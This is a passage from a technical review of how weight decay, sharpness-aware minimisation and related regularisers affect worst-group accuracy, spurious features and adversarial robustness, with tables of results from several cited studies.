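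Flatness may still not be the cause, because Cha and colleagues did not vary it separately from weight averaging. Averaging weights also reduces the random variation between training steps, much as averaging the predictions of several networks does. The shift also differs from the one in Waterbirds. A sketch of a dog lacks the colours and textures of a photograph, but no single feature was paired with the label in training and then separated from it at test time.

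### How sharpness-aware minimisation works

Foret and colleagues designed SAM to minimise the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights. Finding that point exactly would be too slow, so they approximate the loss by a straight line:

$$L(w+\epsilon) \approx L(w) + \epsilon\cdot\nabla L(w).$$

Among all changes of length $\rho$, the one along the gradient raises this approximation most. Each SAM step therefore has three parts:

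1. Calculate the gradient at the current weights $w$.
2. Move uphill to $\tilde w = w + \rho\,\nabla L(w)/\|\nabla L(w)\|$ and calculate the gradient there.
3. Return to $w$ and take an ordinary step with the second gradient: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\nabla L(\tilde w)$.

The method needs two gradient calculations per step, so it takes roughly twice as long as SGD.

In experiments by Mason-Williams and colleagues, SAM improved accuracy but usually made the measured minima sharper. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was highest at $\rho = 0.25$, at 83.5% with a Fisher–Rao norm of 8.7, compared with 72.0% and 0.032 for the baseline. At $\rho = 0.5$, the norm rose to 14.8 and accuracy fell to 62.9%. Only the smallest value, $\rho = 0.0025$, gave a flatter network than the baseline, with a modest gain in accuracy to 73.3%.

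SAM still lowers the loss at one particularly bad point at distance $\rho$, as designed, and that loss is a different quantity from the Fisher–Rao norm or relative flatness. But the results make it doubtful that flatness in general explains why SAM helps.

### Balanced learning of easy and hard features

Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) argue in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* that SAM temporarily weakens the features a network already uses well, which leaves more of the training signal for the others. This explanation does not depend on flatness.

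They studied this with artificial data in which two features each determine the label. The easy one is linear, and the hard one is a pair of interlocking spirals. The network computes a separate number for each, $\Phi_e$ and $\Phi_h$, and adds them with weights $v_e$ and $v_h$. With the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the gradient for one example with label $y$ is

$$-y\;\sigma\big(-y(v_e\Phi_e+v_h\Phi_h)\big)\,\big(v_e\nabla\Phi_e+v_h\nabla\Phi_h\big).$$

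The factor with $\sigma$ determines how much the example counts. In the last bracket, $v_e$ and $v_h$ act as learning rates for the two features.

Springer and colleagues simplified SAM so that its uphill move changes only $v_e$ and $v_h$. Suppose that $y = 1$, both weights are 1, $\Phi_e = 2.4$ and $\Phi_h = 0.7$. The uphill direction lowers the weights in proportion to the features, so at $\rho = 0.5$ they become $v_e = 0.52$ and $v_h = 0.86$. This has two effects:

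- The score falls from 3.1 to 1.85, so the example's importance rises from 0.043 to 0.136. Examples that the easy feature already fits keep contributing to learning.
- The hard feature now has a learning rate 1.65 times that of the easy one, where before the two were equal.

In the experiments, SGD learned the linear feature but represented the spiral poorly. The simplified SAM learned both features, and its representation of the spiral improved as $\rho$ increased.

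To find out whether these effects caused the improvement, Springer and colleagues trained networks without the uphill move and instead fixed the ratio of $v_h$ to $v_e$ by hand, in the importance factor, the learning rates or both. Each change improved the spiral feature, and together they matched the simplified SAM. The same benefit appeared without any search for a flat region, so flatness is not needed to explain it, at least in the artificial task.

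The evidence from real networks is less complete. Examples counted more equally under SAM on Waterbirds and CelebA, as expected from the first effect. But Springer and colleagues could not check the second effect in these networks, because real networks do not keep features in separate units.

They also measured how well a new linear layer, trained on data in which the two features are uncorrelated, could predict each feature. CIFAR-MNIST resembles the MNIST-CIFAR data of Barsbey and colleagues, and FMNIST-MNIST uses pictures of clothing instead of the CIFAR photographs. The table gives the error in per cent, averaged over four runs.

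| Dataset | Feature | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | bird type | 11.7 | 7.8 |
| Waterbirds | background | 21.8 | 19.7 |
| CelebA | hair colour | 10.9 | 8.7 |
| CelebA | gender | 20.9 | 15.1 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | digit | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | photograph | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| FMNIST-MNIST | digit | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| FMNIST-MNIST | clothing | 11.6 | 10.5 |

SAM lowered the error for nearly every feature, though the difference for the Waterbirds background is about as large as the variation between runs. Weight decay was the same for both optimisers, so it cannot explain the gains. SAM also produced better features on three of the benchmarks that Cha and colleagues used. On clip art from OfficeHome, for example, a new final layer trained on that domain reached 74.5% accuracy with SAM and 71.6% without it.

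The hard feature in this study is the one that the SGD network represents less well, which on Waterbirds and CelebA was the spurious feature. SAM made the bird easier to predict from the network's features, which should help last-layer retraining, but it seems to have made the background easier to predict too. Springer and colleagues did not report worst-group accuracy for the original final layers, so it is unknown whether those layers relied less on the background.

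## Evidence from other shifts and from large pretrained models

There is less evidence on weight decay outside the standard group benchmarks, where at least a few training examples contradict the spurious feature. The strength of decay strongly affected several methods for hiding a planted shortcut. It also affects robustness to small adversarial perturbations, which is a separate property. There is little direct evidence either way for large pretrained models.

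### Planted decoys and annotation masks

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* studies images with added decoys. DecoyMNIST adds a small grey patch to a corner of each handwritten digit image. The shade of the patch identifies the digit in every training image but is unrelated to it in the test images. DecoyDERM does the same with coloured patches on medical images of skin. Reweighting and group DRO cannot help when the patch matches the label in every training example, so the methods in this study use masks that mark the irrelevant pixels.

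The oldest method, "right for the right reasons" (R3), penalises the network's sensitivity to the marked pixels. If the mask $m$ is 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 for the rest, its loss for one image is

$$\ell(f(x),y) + \lambda_m\,\|m\odot\nabla_x f(x)\|^2 + \beta\,\|w\|^2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The last term is an ordinary L2 penalty. IBP-Ex instead limits how far the output can move when the marked pixels change. The paper's own methods extend R3's penalty to a region around each image. Adv-R4 searches that region for the worst case, while Cert-R4 calculates a provable upper limit. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

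| Method | DecoyMNIST | DecoyDERM |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 22.4 | 48.4 |
| R3 | 85.4 | 68.3 |
| IBP-Ex | 83.7 | 67.5 |
| IBP-Ex with R3 | 88.1 | 70.1 |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5 | 70.5 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7 | 78.1 |

The researchers then gave masks to only some of the training images and kept all other settings the same. To their surprise, accuracy hardly changed for any method that used weight decay. They therefore trained each method across a grid of decay strengths and shares of images with masks, and plotted the accuracies as heat maps.

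On DecoyMNIST, three older methods quickly lost accuracy as weight decay moved away from its tuned value. Adv-R4 showed the same pattern more weakly. The share of images with masks made no difference to any of these four methods. Cert-R4, which the researchers had tuned without weight decay, had about the same accuracy at every strength of decay, and its accuracy collapsed only when no image had a mask.

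That collapse shows that the grid included training without masks. Without masks, R3's mask term vanishes, which leaves ERM with an L2 penalty. If R3's accuracy really was the same there, weight decay alone can explain it. The ERM row in the table does not test this, because that baseline had no regularisation. ERM with tuned weight decay would have been the fairer comparison.

The same problem affects the paper's main test of scarce masks, in which the researchers reduced weight decay in proportion to the share of masks. The performance of R3 and IBP-Ex fell rapidly, but given the heat maps, the weaker decay may have caused much of the drop.

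The norm theory suggests an untested explanation for why weight decay might help on DecoyMNIST. Suppose the ten shades are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, so that neighbouring digits differ by 1/9. A linear classifier that uses only the shade must change the difference between the scores of two neighbouring digits from 1 to −1 over that gap, which takes a slope of 18. The shapes of two digits differ in many pixels at once, so a smaller norm may be enough to separate them. DecoyDERM has only two classes and larger patches, so the shortcut needs a smaller norm there.

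The DecoyDERM results are less clear. Most methods lost a little accuracy as masks became scarcer. The accuracy of R3, alone or combined with IBP-Ex, varied little with either mask scarcity or the strength of weight decay. The paper takes this as a sign that weight decay plays a huge role, but accuracy that hardly changes with the strength of decay is poor evidence for that.

Heavy regularisation can also suppress core features. On ISIC, a set of skin-lesion photographs in which about half of the benign cases show coloured patches, R3 raised worst-group accuracy from 51.7% to 63.0% but lowered average accuracy from 82.0% to 72.5%. The network's input gradients became more than 200 times less variable in the marked region, and also in the rest of the image. The paper concludes that the network trained with R3 learned poorly from every region, and argues that R3 depends on heavy weight regularisation,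 which reduces sensitivity to relevant and irrelevant pixels alike.

### Margins in input space

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the classifier fail. Attacks on images commonly limit the change in each pixel to 8/255 of its range. Moving a waterbird from water to land is very different, because it changes many background pixels by a large amount and leaves the bird unchanged.

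The relevant margin is the distance from an input to the decision boundary. For a linear classifier this distance is

$$\frac{y\,(w\cdot x)}{\|w\|} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{y\,(w\cdot x)}{\|w\|_1},$$

where the first form measures the total length of the change and the second measures the largest change in any pixel. $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The first form equals the normalised margin. The second can differ from it greatly, because $\|w\|_1$ may be anywhere from 1 to 55 times $\|w\|$ for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. In a deep network, the distance is roughly the margin divided by the length of its gradient with respect to the input. The normalised margin divides by a power of the weight norm instead, so a wider normalised margin need not mean a greater distance.

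Robustness to perturbations can favour the spurious feature. In the simplified Waterbirds example described earlier, the bird signal was $\pm 0.1$ and the background signal was $\pm 1$. A perturbation of length 0.2 can flip every prediction of a classifier that uses the bird signal. The same perturbation can't flip any prediction of a classifier that uses the background, even though that classifier is wrong on every minority example.

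In practice, a model can also be robust to distribution shift but not to adversarial attack. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) evaluates CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Its accuracy was 62.6% on shifted versions of ImageNet but 0% under adversarial attack on shifted data.

### Weight decay in adversarial training

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst permitted perturbation of each example:

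$$\min_w\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \ell(w; x_i+\delta, y_i).$$

For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation moves every input coordinate by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which lowers the margin $m_i$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. The logistic loss becomes $\ln(1+e^{-(m_i-\varepsilon\|w\|_1)})$, so adversarial training also penalises $\|w\|_1$. Unlike weight decay, this penalty is inside the loss and fades once margins are large.

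In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) described adversarial training as shifting the data relative to the loss and weight decay as rescaling them. They argued that weight decay appeared superior because it stayed stable in more situations and reduced all the generalisation errors they considered. They also combined the two methods, and later work has mostly studied weight decay within adversarial training.

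In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested how sensitive that combination is. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and measured accuracy on clean images, under a ten-step gradient attack, and under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks. The table gives the accuracies in per cent for two sizes of Wide ResNet.

| Network | Weight decay | Clean | Ten-step attack | AutoAttack |
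|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0001 | 85.9 | 49.5 | 46.4 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | 86.1 | 52.1 | 48.7 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | 86.1 | 56.6 | 52.2 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0001 | 86.2 | 49.7 | 47.6 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | 86.7 | 51.4 | 49.0 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | 87.0 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

A fivefold increase in weight decay raised accuracy under the ten-step attack by 7 to 8 points but changed clean accuracy by less than 1 point, so tuning weight decay on clean accuracy would hardly have revealed the difference. About twenty earlier methods had used decay strengths between 0.0001 and 0.0005, so some of the reported differences between methods may come from weight decay. For example, Pang and colleagues showed that raising the decay of TRADES, a well-known method, from 0.0002 to 0.0005 improved its accuracy under AutoAttack by 2 to 4 points.

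More decay is not always better. With several other activation functions, a strength of 0.0005 gave much worse models than 0.00005.

Pang and colleagues plotted cross-sections around test images and found larger distances to the decision boundary with stronger weight decay. Networks with weak decay learned faster but started to lose robust accuracy earlier. Lowering the learning rate before this decline did not remove the advantage of strong decay, so that advantage cannot come only from preventing late overfitting.

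The effective learning rate may be part of the explanation. The networks used batch normalisation and a learning rate of 0.1 for the first 100 epochs, or about 39,000 steps. The earlier formula implies that weights approach equilibrium within about 2,500 steps even at the weakest decay. At equilibrium, the strongest decay gives an effective learning rate about 2.2 times ($\sqrt5$) that of the weakest. The experiment did not separate this effect from that of the weight norm.

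Researchers have since looked for other causes of lost robustness. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) links the decline in robustness after a drop in the learning rate to curvature that keeps rising as training continues.

Fast adversarial training, which saves time by using a one-step attack, can fail more abruptly. Partway through training, accuracy under multi-step attacks can collapse to nearly zero while the network still resists the one-step attack. According to *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the weights drift in a direction that hardly changes the training loss, so training doesn't reverse the drift. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. The collapse did not occur in any run that used a modified base method and reset the weights to that average whenever validation robustness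 fell.

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), an L2 penalty did not prevent catastrophic overfitting, and the network still lost its robustness late in training. Pang and colleagues had earlier found that stronger weight decay raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about 1 point in a 15-epoch run of a fast adversarial training method. Weight decay can therefore improve robustness when training remains stable, even if it does not prevent catastrophic overfitting.

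### Decay towards zero and decay towards the pretrained weights

For fine-tuning, the point towards which the penalty pulls the weights may matter as much as its strength. Ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine proposed an alternative in 2018, L2-SP, in which SP stands for "starting point". If $w_0$ contains the pretrained weights and $v$ the new final layer, which has no pretrained values, the objective is

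$$L(w,v) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\|w-w_0\|^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\|v\|^2.$$

The difference is largest for weights about which the fine-tuning data provide little information. Take a single weight, and let the training loss have curvature $h$ and a minimum at $w^*$. Decay towards zero and L2-SP then lead to

$$\frac{h\,w^*}{h+\lambda} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{h\,w^*+\alpha\,w_0}{h+\alpha}.$$

Suppose the pretrained weight is 1 and is already right for the new task, but the loss on the new data hardly depends on it, so $h = 0.01$. With a penalty of 0.1, decay towards zero reduces the weight to 0.09, while L2-SP leaves it at 1. Decay towards zero could therefore remove a feature for recognising rare birds because few training images show them. This probably happened in the earlier BERT sweep.

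L2-SP also preserves spurious features. If the best value for the weight were 0, L2-SP would still leave it at 0.91. Its benefit therefore depends on what the pretrained network already encodes. Staying close to the pretrained weights should do little harm on Waterbirds, because their features describe the birds well. The features are much less useful on MultiNLI, so the network has to move away from those weights.

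L2-SP resists changes in the direction of the weights, so unlike decay towards zero, it also restricts the function that a layer followed by normalisation computes. It has the same form as the penalty in Zhai and colleagues' theory, so reweighting may likewise matter only if the penalty keeps the training loss above zero.

Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) note in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* that researchers usually freeze pretrained encoders or give them little or no weight decay, to limit forgetting. Research on robust fine-tuning, such as *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025), still cites the L2-SP paper. A direct comparison would fine-tune the same network once with weight decay and once with L2-SP, and report worst-group accuracy before and after last-layer retraining.

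### Model size and class balancing in pretrained networks

In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues (2020), reducing the size of a reweighted model helped minority groups, much as a strong penalty did. Two later studies examined how model size affects pretrained networks during fine-tuning.

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied depth and width under ERM in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They trained three families of image networks and BERT until average training accuracy was close to 100%. Larger pretrained models had lower worst-group error on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, going from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-152 reduced this error by about 18%. Size made little difference on two CelebA tasks, or for networks that started from random weights. These results are consistent with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who saw no harm from size under ERM.

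LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) studied class balancing, which needs only class labels, not group labels, in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*. They compared subsetting and upweighting, which apply subsampling and reweighting to classes instead of groups, with upsampling, which draws examples from the smaller class more often.

On CelebA and CivilComments, upsampling and upweighting raised worst-group accuracy at first, but it then collapsed to about the level of training without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the networks overfitted the minority group within the smaller class, such as blond men, because training repeated or weighted those examples so heavily. The collapse also resembles the way reweighting loses its effect in networks that fit all their training data. Well-chosen early stopping seemed to reduce the collapse.

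Subsetting helped on CelebA, where it kept all the blond men, but hurt on Waterbirds, where the larger class, landbirds, contains a minority group of its own. Cutting the landbirds to match the number of waterbirds leaves about 56 of the 184 landbirds pictured over water. A mixture, which removes some of the larger class and then upsamples the smaller one, did best on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%).

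With suitable class balancing, larger pretrained models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, with gains of up to 12 points among models that fitted all the training data and up to 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, larger models did no better or did worse, most clearly on CivilComments. Average accuracy rose with size in either case, so measuring it alone would have missed the problem.

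Neither study varied weight decay within a series of model sizes, and both used very weak decay. LaBonte and colleagues used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.0001, so each step shrank each weight by at most a billionth. Over a whole training run, decay alone would have shrunk each weight by no more than about 0.02% on any of their datasets. For Pham and colleagues' pretrained ResNets of varying depth, the corresponding figure on Waterbirds is at most about 0.2%.

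These experiments used almost no weight decay. They show that, even without a strong penalty, large pretrained networks can do better on minority groups than small ones. They leave open whether a penalty strong enough to prevent a perfect fit would have stopped the collapse under upsampling and upweighting.

### Vision-language and language models

Char and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch with different amounts of weight decay. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. It classifies an image without further training (zero-shot) by choosing the class description whose representation is most similar to the image's. The researchers combined five sizes of image encoder with six sizes of text encoder and trained each pair on two sets of captioned images. They averaged performance over 30 zero-shot tasks, including ImageNet and five shifted versions of it.

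For most image encoders, zero-shot performance peaked with a moderately sized text encoder and declined with larger ones. Char and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting by the text encoder. Stronger weight decay on the text encoder alone reversed the decline and beat the best result for the same image encoder under standard decay. Stronger decay on the image encoder alone lowered performance. Decaying both equally was usually worse than decaying the text encoder alone, and otherwise about as good.

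The right strength of weight decay thus differed between two parts of one model. The larger text encoders did not harm the image features, since a new linear classifier on those features did as well as before or better. The match between images and their captions did deteriorate, and stronger weight decay on the text encoder restored it. This resembles the finding on CelebA that weight decay changed how the final layer used the features without improving the features themselves. However, the reported gain is an average over all 30 tasks, most of which do not involve a shifted version of ImageNet, and it does not show whether the models relied less on spurious features.

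*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* varied weight decay during pretraining and then measured performance after fine-tuning, including on mathematical problems. Models pretrained with more decay performed better after fine-tuning. In one part of the study, covering 216 fine-tuned models, this pattern held across different fine-tuning settings. But the better performance could come from core features, spurious ones or both.

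A brief search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that varied weight decay in a large language or vision-language model and separately measured shortcut use, worst-group accuracy or accuracy on shifted data. *The Geometry of Robustness* measured shifted accuracy for fine-tuned CLIP models, but its sensitivity analysis covered five settings that did not include weight decay. The nearest evidence is still the BERT sweep on MultiNLI by Izmailov and colleagues, which used a model that is small by current standards and tested only decay towards zero.
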